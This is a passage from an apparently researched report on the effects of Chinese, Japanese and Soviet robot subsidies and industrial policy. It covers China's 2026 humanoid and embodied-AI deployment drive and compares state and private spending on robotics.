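Better evidence on cause and effect exists for the years after 2015. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change after a policy starts. China never published a list of beneficiaries, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and treated any manufacturer that mentioned the plan as a participant. Their main sample covers 1,657 companies, including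 718 participants, from 2011 to 2018.

Participants received about 20% more innovation subsidies than they otherwise would have, but their total subsidies did not clearly increase. Their research spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points of sales, compared with a sample average of under 4%. There was no statistically significant gain in patents, profit margins or productivity. The results for total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor, capital and materials used, are compatible with anything from a 2% loss to a gain of nearly 5%, so a large early gain is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

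Companies that mention a plan in their annual reports may not be typical of those it helps. SCCEI, a Stanford research center on China's economy, notes in a summary of the later published version that participants were already more productive and better subsidized before 2015. Branstetter and Li tested the results by treating every company in the targeted industries as a participant. The productivity result held, but the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer significant. Their study covers all ten industries, from ships to medicines, and its productivity result is limited evidence about automation because China could have installed many more robots without making its companies more productive.

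Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* is more favorable, finding that Chinese companies have come much closer to the technological frontier and caught up in several sectors, although they still trail foreign competitors in most. They advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large domestic market (often with state support), or had no established global leader. The two accounts can both be right, because Rhodium Group looks at whole sectors without isolating the plan's effect, which Branstetter and Li try to do.

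The best evidence on robots comes from *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024), a working paper by an economist at the London School of Economics. Ma found 244 city-level subsidies for buying robots and used the differences in when cities introduced them. He compared cities that had a subsidy with other cities, weighted so that their earlier trends matched.

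After a subsidy began, applications for robot patents rose by 13.6% and the number of robot makers by 29.5%. Ma had no city-level data on robots in use, so he treats the growth of local suppliers, which many of the subsidies favored, as evidence that demand rose. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a subsidy for local robots can also encourage companies to start making robots to collect it.

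The subsidies helped big manufacturers most. Revenue at larger companies rose by 7.8% and employment by 5.8%, while the number of new manufacturing companies fell by 14%. Ma argues that big companies gained more because they can borrow more cheaply. With a 20% subsidy, a buyer must still finance the other 80% of a robot's price, so companies with good credit buy most of the robots, cut their prices and take customers from the rest. In his model, a 20% subsidy increases demand for robots by 65% and output by 1.2%, but lowers total factor productivity by 2.4%, because too many robots go to companies that can borrow cheaply rather than to those that would gain most from them.

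If this is right, a subsidy can make a country automate faster while making it less efficient. JAROL avoided part of the problem by giving smaller companies the credit they lacked, but only on a tiny scale.

### Who could refuse a bad robot

Japan also counted robots generously, so generous counting can't explain the Soviet failure. Japan's robot association included hand-operated manipulators and fixed-sequence machines, which other countries often left out. But a Japanese company that bought a useless robot lost its own money, and it could buy the next one from another of the country's about 140 robot makers. JAROL's customers had to keep paying for five years, so they had little reason to lease a robot they didn't expect to use.

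China falls somewhere in between. Subsidies made up 40% of the net profits of its four listed robot companies in 2016, and many cities favored local suppliers, which protected companies whose robots might not have sold otherwise. But factory owners could still buy foreign robots, so a Chinese robot maker with a poor product might survive on subsidies for a while but couldn't make the country's car plants depend on it. Foreign companies made 71% of the robots produced in China in 2017.

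Competition among buyers and suppliers seems the most likely reason robots did useful work in Japan and China but often didn't in the Soviet Union, though three countries are too few to prove it. Soviet robot makers also had worse chips and less access to Western technology, which would have hurt them under any system of incentives.

China's robot density target illustrates another problem with planning by numbers, which is that revised statistics can change whether a target was met. The target was 150 robots per 10,000 workers. Ma reports that China had 246 in 2020, according to the figures available at the time. For the same stock of robots, IFR's revised series implies a density of only about 78, or about half the target.

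China's later plans focus more on the use of robots. In January 2023, seventeen government departments jointly issued the "Robot Plus" plan, which aimed to double manufacturing robot density between 2020 and 2025. It also chose ten fields, including farming and health care, and called for at least 200 model applications. Density more than doubled by the revised figures, but it was already rising quickly when the plan began, so it is unclear how much the plan contributed. The government's program for humanoid robots began later in 2023.

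### How much military rivalry mattered

Military rivalry had almost nothing to do with Japan's robot drive. Officials told GAO that their reasons were productivity, labor shortages, safety and exports. The same report says Japan's aircraft industry made about 85% of its sales to defense customers, so GAO's investigators were not overlooking military motives. The international rivalry that did influence Japanese technology policy was commercial, with MITI wanting Japanese computer makers to catch up with IBM.

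Soviet leaders had military reasons to automate. According to the CIA, Gorbachev wanted a stronger industrial base to compete with the West both economically and militarily. But rivalry with the West also held automation back. Western export controls limited the technology that Soviet factories could buy, and the Soviet chip industry specialized in military circuits while computers for civilian factories remained scarce. It seems likely that weapons took chips that robots would have used, but the CIA does not show this.

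China's motives are harder to separate. Made in China 2025 was meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and officials connected technology with national survival. In a 2016 plan quoted by Cheng and colleagues, the State Council said China "fell into backwardness and took beatings" because it missed earlier industrial revolutions. That reasoning is clearly about power between states, but the documents promoting robots also describe them as an answer to a shrinking workforce, and the factory owners who bought most of them were worried about wages.

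Rivalry also changed how China presented its policy. In March 2018 US government investigators listed Made in China 2025 among the Chinese practices they considered unfair, and the Trump administration used their findings to justify tariffs. China's industry ministry had put the plan's name in the title of a 2017 funding notice. It left the name out of the 2018 notice for the same program, but the funding continued.

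Other governments responded with their own subsidies. In an article for the economists' network CEPR, Branstetter and Li compare Made in China 2025 with the American and European CHIPS Acts, which subsidize semiconductor production. They warn that such programs could develop like an arms race, even though their study found little evidence that the Chinese program had made companies more productive.

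## China's current program for humanoid robots and embodied AI

China's program for humanoid robots began in late 2023. Earlier robot policies mostly helped factories buy machines that already worked, but this program promotes machines that mostly can't do a worker's job yet, so few factory owners would buy one to save labor. Humanoids are the most visible part of a wider push for embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Embodied AI also includes four-legged robots, drones and driverless cars.

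### From a priority in Beijing to a robot at work

China's current program began with *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, guidance on humanoid robots from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The guidance set targets for Chinese companies to mass-produce humanoids by 2025 and have a secure supply chain by 2027. It described humanoids as both a new high ground of technological competition and a new engine of growth.

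In March 2025 the government listed embodied AI in its annual work report, which sets priorities for officials across the country. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model two months earlier persuaded party leaders that Chinese AI was ready to move into factories. The government asked for further action in its 2026 work report, and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) names embodied AI as a new driver of growth, as Zhang Yiyi (2026) notes in *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*.

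These documents set out the leadership's priorities for provincial and city officials, who then write their own plans. Many of the local targets are similar. According to China Electronics News' *政策助力机器人驶上快车道*, the city of Beijing aims for at least 100 technical breakthroughs, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale uses by 2027. A draft plan for Anhui province sets targets of 100 breakthroughs, 50 products and 80 uses. But Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found some specialization, with Beijing concentrating on chips, Shanghai on parts such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles.

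Local governments also supply money, through investment funds in Beijing and Shanghai and direct payments to companies from some districts. Under Minhang District Economic Commission's *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), a company in that part of Shanghai can recover up to 30% of the cost of developing core robot parts, capped at 30 million yuan, once the product is on sale. The district covers the same share of computing costs, up to 5 million yuan a year.

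Robots also need data about physical work, which is much scarcer than text. At a center in Wuhan, 40 trainers operate robots in mock factories, offices and homes, producing more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, according to the state-run Global Times' *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). Beijing Municipal Government's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划* calls for a dataset of about ten million entries. If the entries are comparable, the Wuhan center would need about 500 days to collect that many. Private companies can build their own centers, as the robot maker AgiBot has, but they have little reason to share the data with competitors. The state therefore has a reason to pay for data even when no single company would.

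Shared data is less useful when companies' hardware and software differ. According to TechNode, China released its first national framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI in February 2026, covering parts, complete machines, uses, safety and ethics. In the same month, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026), state-owned companies under the central government formed an embodied AI consortium with private companies, universities and research institutes. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises those state-owned companies, guided the effort.

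### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 MIIT and SASAC gave local governments and state-owned companies less than six months to show that robots could do real jobs. *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) summarizes the requirements in English. Ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, must each choose at least 20 workplaces where robots can train, and each participating central state company must choose at least ten. The deadlines are 30 June for work plans and 30 November for final reports.

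At each workplace, the organization that will use the robots forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider and suppliers of parts and AI models. The user opens its premises, changes them as little as possible and supplies data on how the work is done. The robots practice there. The user or an outside body then tests how often they succeed and whether they are safe and worth the money. If they pass, the province or state company is supposed to install them at similar sites.

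The Beijing Municipal Government's planning form for the directive, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, gives an example in which ten robots take over a test at the end of a battery production line, where workers plug in connectors carrying several hundred volts. Each robot must place a connector to within half a millimeter, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The form describes this as a job without workers. But at one connection every 15 seconds, a 99% success rate still allows 2.4 failures an hour for each robot, or 24 for all ten, so someone would have to stay nearby unless the robots can correct their own mistakes.

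Reports of the overall target differ. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) gives it as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026. The looser Chinese wording, quoted in Xinhua's *实景实训行动启动 人形机器人加速开启“作业模式”* (2026), calls for the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand, so officials could declare success with far fewer at work. The planning form also allows them to count four-legged robots. The goal of more than 100 valuable uses is a little harder to inflate, because nearly identical workplaces count as one on the form.

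Quotas like these recall the Soviet robot program, in which factories had to accept machines they didn't want. The Chinese directive guards against this better, by calling for tests of the robots' usefulness and encouraging "humanoid robots as a service", where the customer leases a robot or pays according to the work it does. A customer who pays by the task can stop paying when the robot fails, so the robot maker bears more of the loss. Payment by the task is therefore a stronger check than Japan's JAROL leases, which ran for about five years.

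State-owned companies may still find it awkward to refuse. SASAC oversees them, helped write the directive and tracks their progress. The two agencies also promise to favor strong performers in future policies and projects. A manager might keep a mediocre robot because it helps meet the quota. The company using a robot can also test it itself, which makes it easy to produce a generous result.

Zhang Jiaqi (2026) reports in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* that companies were testing or using embodied AI in more than 300 priority settings by October. If each setting had ten robots, as in the battery example, the total would be about 3,000. Reaching 10,000 would take larger sites or repeating the deployments at many more workplaces. The October figures covered production and the number of settings, but not how many robots worked every day.

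### How many humanoids China makes

Counts of humanoid robots differ by a factor of two. The 2025 counts come from *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China; Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026); and the news agency Xinhua, as cited in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). For the first half of 2026, two market research companies counted shipments worldwide. MIIT and an industry committee counted only Chinese robots, in a report covered by Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

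| Period | What the figure covers | Humanoids | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Production in China | 12,800 | MERICS |
| 2025 | Shipments by Chinese makers | 14,400 | Xinhua |
| 2025 | Shipments by Chinese makers | about 17,000 | Economic Information Daily |
| First half of 2026 | World shipments | about 19,100 | Smart Analytics Global |
| First half of 2026 | World shipments | about 22,500 | Counterpoint (calculated from AgiBot's share) |
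| First half of 2026 | Shipments by Chinese makers | over 40,000 | Industry committee |
| First half of 2026 | Production in China | over 40,000 | MIIT |

The official 40,000 may be a running total. According to Zhang Jiaqi, China had made that many "by the end of June", which could include earlier years. Chinese makers shipped at least 14,400 humanoids in 2025 and, by the lower count, around 18,500 in the first half of 2026, or about 33,000 in total. But other reports explicitly give 40,000 as the figure for six months. The market researchers may also have left out small or wheeled robots that the ministry includes.

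MIIT expects China's humanoid robot production to pass 100,000 in 2026. An official announced the forecast in July, according to The Nation's *China expects humanoid robot production to pass 100,000 in 2026* (2026), and another repeated it in October. Cheap consumer robots, which count the same as robots that replace factory workers, could make up a good part of that total. PrimeBOT, whose personal robots start at 19,999 yuan, doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace it would make nearly 19,000 more by the end of the year, about as many humanoids as the world shipped in the first half by the lower count.

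Given these numbers, the difficulty of the June target depends on which robots count. Chinese companies had probably already sold 10,000 humanoids in 2026 when the two agencies set the goal, but getting 10,000 of them to do a regular job would be a very large step.

### What the machines do

MERICS found that humanoids made in 2025 went mainly to training centers, research laboratories, logistics companies and factories. Those in factories mostly did limited jobs, such as carrying loads or sorting parts, in small trials. The founder of UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, said they were only half as efficient as people. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines still struggle when they have to depart from a programmed routine.

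Parcel sorting is among the better examples of useful work. At a mail center in Hangzhou, the state-owned China Post uses 45 robots to pick up small parcels, scan them and feed them into the sorting line. Global Times' *Largest embodied AI robot cluster enters mass parcel-feeding duty at postal hub* reports that each robot handles more than 1,500 parcels an hour, compared with a planned 1,200. The figures come from the manufacturer, Robotera, which doesn't say how fast a person does the same job or how often someone has to help the robots.

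At that rate, about 17,600 robots working day and night could feed every parcel in China once, even at the average pace of the 2025 Double 11 shopping festival. Chinese factories can already build that many humanoids in a year, but most of them can't do this job. In August, Robotera reported having a little over 100 parcel robots at 15 warehouses. AgiBot shipped more than 8,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. After one of its G2 robots worked an eight-hour shift at a tablet factory on a live broadcast, the company planned to have 100 G2s at work by the third quarter. Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* reports that AgiBot used 110 robots in a single dance in October.

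Hands are a particular weakness. MERICS lists cable assembly and inserting small parts among the hardest tasks for humanoids, which makes the directive's battery example look ambitious. Some specialized robots are already more useful. A Zhejiang company claims that its wall-climbing robots can grind and inspect the welds of a large spherical tank in four days, a job that takes workers on scaffolding between 15 days and a month. This fits Lee's prediction that simpler machines would do most of the work.

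The price is also too high for most factories. MERICS puts a typical Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites a securities company's estimate that one must cost no more than 160,000 yuan to be worth buying. The estimate assumes a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and a buyer who wants the money back within two years. A 400,000-yuan robot that replaced one worker would take five years to pay for itself. A 30% subsidy, about the most MERICS found local governments paying toward automation projects, would reduce that to three and a half years. A robot working at half a person's speed would need two shifts to replace one worker.

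### Too many robot makers

In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, counted about 150 companies making humanoids. One of its representatives warned that an overcrowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Much of the crowding probably comes from policy. When the leadership sends every province the same signal, many support a local robot maker, as they did with electric vehicle makers.

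The directive could steer orders to the best machines if the tests are honest. But local quotas also give officials an easy way to find customers for a weak local company, which could keep it in business for another year. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that the industry has shown it can build robots at scale and now has to show that they are reliable and cheap enough to justify that scale.

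Orders can be misleading too. UBTech announced 13,361 advance orders for a lifelike companion robot and promised to deliver at least 10,000 in 2026. By September its founder expected to deliver 1,500 to 2,000, according to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*. Most versions can't walk by themselves. The shortfall is weak evidence about demand from factories, since these are companion robots. More than 20 Chinese robot companies closed or went bankrupt between February 2025 and September 2026, according to Chinese media reports cited in BAQ.kz's *Танцуют, но не работают* (2026), although they include makers of many other kinds of robots.

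### Why the government wants humanoids

Economic growth is the motive that appears most consistently. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer link the program to Xi Jinping's belief that digital technology should serve the "real economy" of physical goods and essential services. He has called for this since 2012, partly because the 2008 financial crisis seemed to show the danger of relying too much on finance. A property crisis and weak consumer spending, which China would have faced even without a rival, made a new source of growth more urgent.

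China's aging population is another reason for the program. Researchers at MIIT's think tank hope robots will care for old people and take dangerous jobs that are hard to fill. But China also has youth unemployment of around 17% and nearly 300 million migrant workers, many of whom robots could displace, so officials talk about robots helping workers rather than replacing them. Unemployment would be a reason to slow the program down if its only purpose were to replace workers.

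Rivalry does more to explain the desire for self-reliance. Chinese robot makers depend heavily on the American company Nvidia for the chips and software that control their machines. German and Japanese companies supply 90% of certain precision screws. MERICS warns that Washington could extend its export controls to robot chips as they become more powerful. Beijing's plan calls for a mostly domestic supply chain by 2027, and the Tianjin Municipal Government's *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案* includes developing local control chips and operating systems.

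Replacing foreign parts with domestic ones may not speed up automation, and in the short run it can conflict with rapid deployment. Copying a German screw doesn't immediately make a robot more useful, and a company that switches to a worse domestic part may end up with a less reliable machine. Domestic production could help later by making parts cheaper or by keeping factories running if foreign supplies stop.

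There is less evidence that military demand drives the program. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer include a stronger military among Beijing's goals and cite PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its writers imagine robots that make their own decisions on the battlefield and keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications. This is evidence of what people in the army hope for, but not of what the army buys.

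MERICS points to "military-civil fusion", a national strategy for sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. It expects robot makers to find defense and police ties harder to avoid, though many try to distance themselves from such work. It also cites a 2025 brief by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, about growing military ties at Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers. Such ties can range from joint research to a large weapons contract, so they are little help in estimating how much the army spends. Neither MERICS nor Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe any PLA orders for humanoids, whether for combat or for its depots and arms factories.

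The nine fields that MIIT lists for the June directive range from manufacturing and warehousing to restaurants and emergency rescue, and none is military (China Electronics News, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”*, 2026). The armed forces could still benefit without placing an order, because factories that make motors, batteries and sensors for humanoids could probably supply military robots too. That gives the government a strategic reason to welcome a large robot industry, but this reason would be hard to distinguish from the economic ones it already has.

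### Policy or supply chains

Jeff Burnstein, president of the American robot industry's association, told Zhang Yiyi that China leads because it has had a national strategy for more than a decade and keeps carrying it out. He also mentioned China's manufacturing strength and ready supply of components. IFR's president also credits China's strategy. Both presidents represent an industry that would gain if other governments followed China's example.

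The other view is that those supply chains and fierce private competition matter most. Chinese companies adapted batteries, cameras and lidar (sensors that measure distance with lasers) from electric vehicles for use in robots. MERICS found that companies such as Unitree can sell at less than half the price of foreign competitors. In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose 56% to 1.8 billion yuan, and its profit reached 387 million yuan. A company that profitable would probably keep making robots if the national program ended, although it might sell fewer.

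The timing also suggests that the June directive did little to cause the boom. World shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, and the directive came out only three weeks before that half ended. Earlier measures, especially local subsidies and training centers, could have helped. It is hard to say how much, because publicly funded purchases by a university laboratory or a city museum may look like private demand in a company's accounts. In 2025 UBTech got a 250-million-yuan order for factory humanoids from a Chinese company it didn't name, so outsiders can't tell whether the buyer was state-owned.

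The two views also overlap, because China's electric vehicle industry grew up with heavy state support. Local governments wasted a lot of money on it, but the companies that survived built the supply chain that robot makers now use. Made in China 2025, which covered both robots and electric vehicles, may therefore have done more for humanoids than the policies that mention them. If China Post and other state companies keep paying for robots by the task after the 2026 deadlines have passed and no quota requires it, the machines are probably worth their cost.

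## State and private spending on robotics compared

Companies pay for most of the world's factory robots. It is hard to say how much governments add, because public robotics budgets mix grants with investments that the state hopes to recover, and some of these budgets run for decades. Military budgets also include drones that are not meant for factories.

The table below converts sums to dollars a year, spreading multi-year totals evenly, except for venture funding, which varies too much for this. Those rows give the actual period. Most of the research budgets come from IFR's 2025 survey of government programs. The Pentagon's latest requests come from Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026), and the sums for China's national venture fund come from Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). There are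 two counts of investment in Chinese embodied AI companies, one from the state broadcaster CGTN and one from Reuters, as cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国机器人产业竞逐AI“大脑” 具身智能半年融资额增五倍*. The last row uses a multiplier from The Robot Report.

| Money | Period | Kind | Yearly flow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, central robot research program | 2024 | Grant | up to $45 million | IFR |
| US National Science Foundation, robotics | 2024 (request) | Grant | about $70 million | IFR |
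| European Union, robotics | 2023–25 | Grant | $61 million | IFR |
| Germany, High-Tech Strategy | to 2026 | Grant | $74 million, if spread over five years | IFR |
| South Korea, robot plan | 2024–28 | Public investment | $26 million | IFR |
| Japan, Moonshot program, all fields | 2020–50 | Grant | $6–15 million | IFR |
| US tax deferral on robots | 2024 | Tax relief | $40–110 million | Calculated below |
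| China, national venture fund, central money, all industries | 2026–35 | Equity | $1.4 billion | Caixin |
| Same fund with outside money, if it meets its target | 2026–35 | Equity, state and private | $14 billion | Caixin |
| Pentagon, autonomy and robotics | 2023 | Military research and procurement | $10.3 billion | IFR |
| Pentagon, autonomous systems | 2026 (request) | Military research and procurement | $13.4 billion | Robohub |
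| Pentagon, autonomous systems and drones | 2027 (request) | Military research and procurement | $53.6 billion | Robohub |
| Chinese embodied AI companies, narrow count | January–March 2026 | Investment, state and private | $2.9 billion in three months | CGTN |
| Chinese embodied AI companies, wide count | January–June 2026 | Investment, state and private | $13 billion in six months | Lianhe Zaobao |
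| Defense technology companies | January–March 2026 | Venture capital | $19.8 billion in three months | Robohub |
| Industrial robots bought worldwide | 2024 | Companies' own purchases | $16.7 billion | IFR |
| Same robots with installation | 2024 | Companies' own purchases | about $50 billion | The Robot Report's multiplier |

The six research programs cost less than $300 million a year in total, under 2% of what factories spend on robots. A country's research budget is also a poor guide to how many robots it uses. South Korea, which has the highest robot density in the world, spends about $26 million a year on its robotics plan.

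The biggest gap in the table is spending by Chinese provinces and cities, which tend to publish a subsidy's rate and cap, as Minhang district does, rather than the total spent. Their purchase subsidies can be estimated only roughly. China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, which would have cost about $9 billion at the world's average price. If 15% of buyers got a subsidy, as in the 2015 survey by Cheng and colleagues, and it covered 20% of the price, the subsidies came to about $270 million. That survey is old and included very few subsidized companies, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower. Even at three times this estimate, subsidies would have covered less than a tenth of what Chinese factories paid for robots.

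Tax relief is easy to miss because it applies to many kinds of equipment. Müller (2025) notes in *World Robotics 2025* that US companies write off robots over five years, while the IFR assumes that a robot lasts twelve. A company that pays 21% tax and borrows at 8% gains about 3.6% of the robot's price by deducting the cost over the shorter period. For all the robots that American factories installed in 2024, the gain would total roughly $40 million, or $110 million if installation costs are included. This tax rule may therefore be worth more to robot buyers than the National Science Foundation's whole robotics budget is to researchers.

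### China's trillion-yuan fund

China announced a national venture capital guidance fund in March 2025. IFR described it as focused on robotics, AI and other advanced technology, and said it was expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. The fund opened in December 2025 and also covers chips and biotechnology. The central government has put in 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), and the 1 trillion yuan is a target for the capital this money will attract.

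According to Zhitong Finance (2025), the fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell what it bought. The central contribution therefore averages about $1.4 billion a year for all industries. If robotics got a tenth of that, which is only a guess, it would receive $140 million a year, or about 1% of what investors put into Chinese embodied AI companies in the first half of 2026 by the wide count. Unlike with a grant, the state gets shares, so it could recover its money or even make a profit.

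China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund pays into three regional funds, which pay into smaller funds that buy shares in companies. Each regional fund has more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). But company records cited in GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) list contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, which total about 122 billion instead of at least 150 billion, though more partners may join later. Some of the 122 billion presumably came from the central government's 100 billion, so adding the two would count that money twice, and adding the smaller funds would count some of it a third time.

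Much of the outside money won't be private either. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists local governments, central state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors among the intended partners. Even if the fund reaches its target, it will have raised less than nine yuan of private money for each yuan of public money.

Japan's Moonshot budget is also easy to misread, because the program runs until 2050 and only some of its ten goals involve robots. IFR gives the budget as both $440 million and 25 billion yen, but 25 billion yen is only about $170 million at 150 yen to the dollar. Either amount is small when spread over thirty years.

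### What the Pentagon counts as robotics

The Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems was about 190 times the National Science Foundation's 2024 request for robotics, and not far below the world's spending on industrial robots. The 2027 request is four times as large. Part of that increase may come from a wider category, since only the 2027 description mentions drones. Congress can change both requests before any money reaches a company.

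Very little of this money is meant for factories. According to Robohub, the Pentagon funds early research and specialized military machines, but its mandate does not include helping companies bring robots into wide civilian use. A military drone adds nothing to the stock of industrial robots, but its manufacturer might automate a production line to fill the order. If 1% of the 2026 request paid for such equipment, that would be $134 million, almost twice the National Science Foundation's robotics budget.

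The Pentagon's budget is the table's clearest example of spending driven by military rivalry. South Korea's plan is about industrial competitiveness, and Moonshot's goals include coping with an aging population. China's motives are mixed. None of the Chinese figures covers the People's Liberation Army, so the table can't show which government spends more on military robots.

Civilian budgets can be just as misleading. IFR's survey of robot programs includes NASA's Artemis program, budgeted at $53 billion over five years, because it develops technology for space missions. But Artemis is mainly an effort to send astronauts to the moon. Counting all of it as robotics would make American civilian spending look about 150 times larger than the National Science Foundation's request.

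### What a working robot costs

IFR's $16.7 billion, by contrast, understates what companies spend to automate. The figure was a record when IFR published it in January 2026, and it most likely refers to 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots. That is about $31,000 per robot, but an arm at that price can't do useful work until someone has programmed it and added a gripper, sensors and a safety fence. The Robot Report says that including software, peripheral equipment and engineering would triple the size of the market. That ratio is a rule of thumb, and a simple job may need much less. Müller notes that easier programming sometimes lets a factory do without a system integrator, a company that builds robots into a complete production setup.

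IFR calculates the world total from prices in the five largest markets. These took 80% of the robots in 2024, so even if prices elsewhere were a quarter higher than IFR assumes, the total would rise by only about 5%. IFR's exclusions affect the total more. It leaves out automated warehouse storage systems and most single-purpose machines, such as equipment that assembles circuit boards, and it counts driverless carts separately, as service robots.

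The cost of installation also makes subsidies less effective. If the robot is a third of the cost of a project, a grant for 20% of the robot's price covers less than 7% of the project's cost. It would cut a payback period of 2.3 years to a little over 2.1, which is still too long for a company that requires payback within two years.

### How much of China's embodied AI money comes from the state

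According to CGTN, more than 30 Chinese embodied AI companies raised about 20 billion yuan in over 50 funding rounds in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. CGTN calls the statistics incomplete and doesn't separate state from private money.

One funding round shows how hard it would be to separate state from private money. In February, Galaxea, which makes robots and the AI models that control them, raised 1 billion yuan, or 5% of the quarter's total. etnet's *【ＡＩ】具身智能公司星海圖完成10億元B輪融資，估值達百億元* (2026) names eleven investors. One is the investment arm of BAIC, a carmaker owned by Beijing's city government. The others include private equity funds, an international fund and a fund of the delivery company Meituan. Nobody has disclosed how much each investor paid. If all eleven had paid the same amount, BAIC's share would have been about 90 million yuan.

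Some investment funds hold both state and private money. Suppose a fund with 60% state money provides 300 million yuan of a billion-yuan round. Counting the full value of every round that a state fund joins gives a billion yuan of state-backed investment. Counting only the fund's contribution gives 300 million, and counting only the state's share of that contribution gives 180 million.

State funds may be more willing to lead investments in chips than in robot software. Huixi Intelligence, which makes chips for robots, raised more than 2.5 billion yuan ($374 million) in 2026. World Journal's *輝羲智能股權融資 規模超過25億人民幣* reports that a Beijing AI industry fund led the latest financing, and that national and local industry funds and private investors also took part. Spirit AI, which develops software to control robots, raised 3 billion yuan within 30 days. Investment companies tied to Lei Jun, the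 chairman of Xiaomi, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, led the last 1 billion yuan, according to World Journal. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, though a preference for chips would fit the government's push for self-reliance.

Reuters, also using data from the research company IT Juzi, reported that companies raised 93.5 billion yuan in 322 deals in the first half of 2026. If this figure and CGTN's are comparable, companies raised 73.5 billion yuan in the second quarter, almost four times as much as in the first. It seems more likely that the two counts cover different sets of companies. According to United Daily News's *陸具身智能融資回歸理性 向家庭服務賽道集中*, the number of deals rose by 137% from a year earlier, which implies about 68 deals a quarter in the first half of 2025. That is more than CGTN counted in the supposedly record first quarter of 2026. The same article says that robot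 "brains" attracted 24.1 billion yuan and that this was over half the total, but it is only about a quarter of 93.5 billion.

Some of the 20 billion yuan came from the state, but these sources don't show what share. Tracing the shareholders of a few companies could give a reasonable estimate, because United Daily News reports that the top 20 took nearly 60% of the money in the first half of the year.

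### How much private investment public money adds

Knowing the state's share still wouldn't show how much difference it made, because that depends on how many companies would have bought robots anyway.

Suppose 100 companies are each considering a $100,000 robot and want their money back within two years. Sixty would get it back in time without help, ten would need 2.2 years, and thirty would need four. A 10% grant for everyone shortens the payback period for the ten to under two years, so seventy companies buy. The government pays $700,000 and the companies pay $6.3 million, of which they would have spent $6 million without the grant. The grant therefore adds $300,000 of private investment, or 43 cents for each public dollar, although officials could claim nine dollars by counting everything the companies spent. If the government paid only the ten hesitant companies, it would spend $100,000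 and add $900,000 of private investment.

More generally, if a subsidy covers a share s of the price and increases purchases by a share g, each public dollar adds this much private spending:

((1 − s)(1 + g) − 1) / (s(1 + g))

A subsidy reduces companies' own spending if purchases grow too little. With a 20% subsidy, purchases have to grow by more than 25% for companies to spend more of their own money than they did before.

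In Ma's model of Chinese robot subsidies, a 20% subsidy raises demand for robots by 65%. If robot prices stay the same, this implies that each yuan of subsidy adds about 0.97 yuan of private spending on robots. That would be a substantial effect, but it comes from a model, and companies may have cut other investments to buy the robots.

Müller, who directs IFR's statistics, doubts that subsidies reach enough new buyers. Müller thinks they help only companies that already see robots as a solution to their problems, and that a lack of system integrators often holds the others back. If integrators are fully booked, a subsidy may just lengthen the queue or let them charge more. Müller wants governments to support integrators instead, but gives no estimate of how many robots this would add.

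He says that tax deductions for investment have worked in Italy and the United Kingdom. Yet Italy's robot installations fell by 16% in 2024 and, according to IFR, by another 11% in 2025. Tax relief may only have led companies to buy robots earlier, but Europe's weak car industry could explain the drop just as well.

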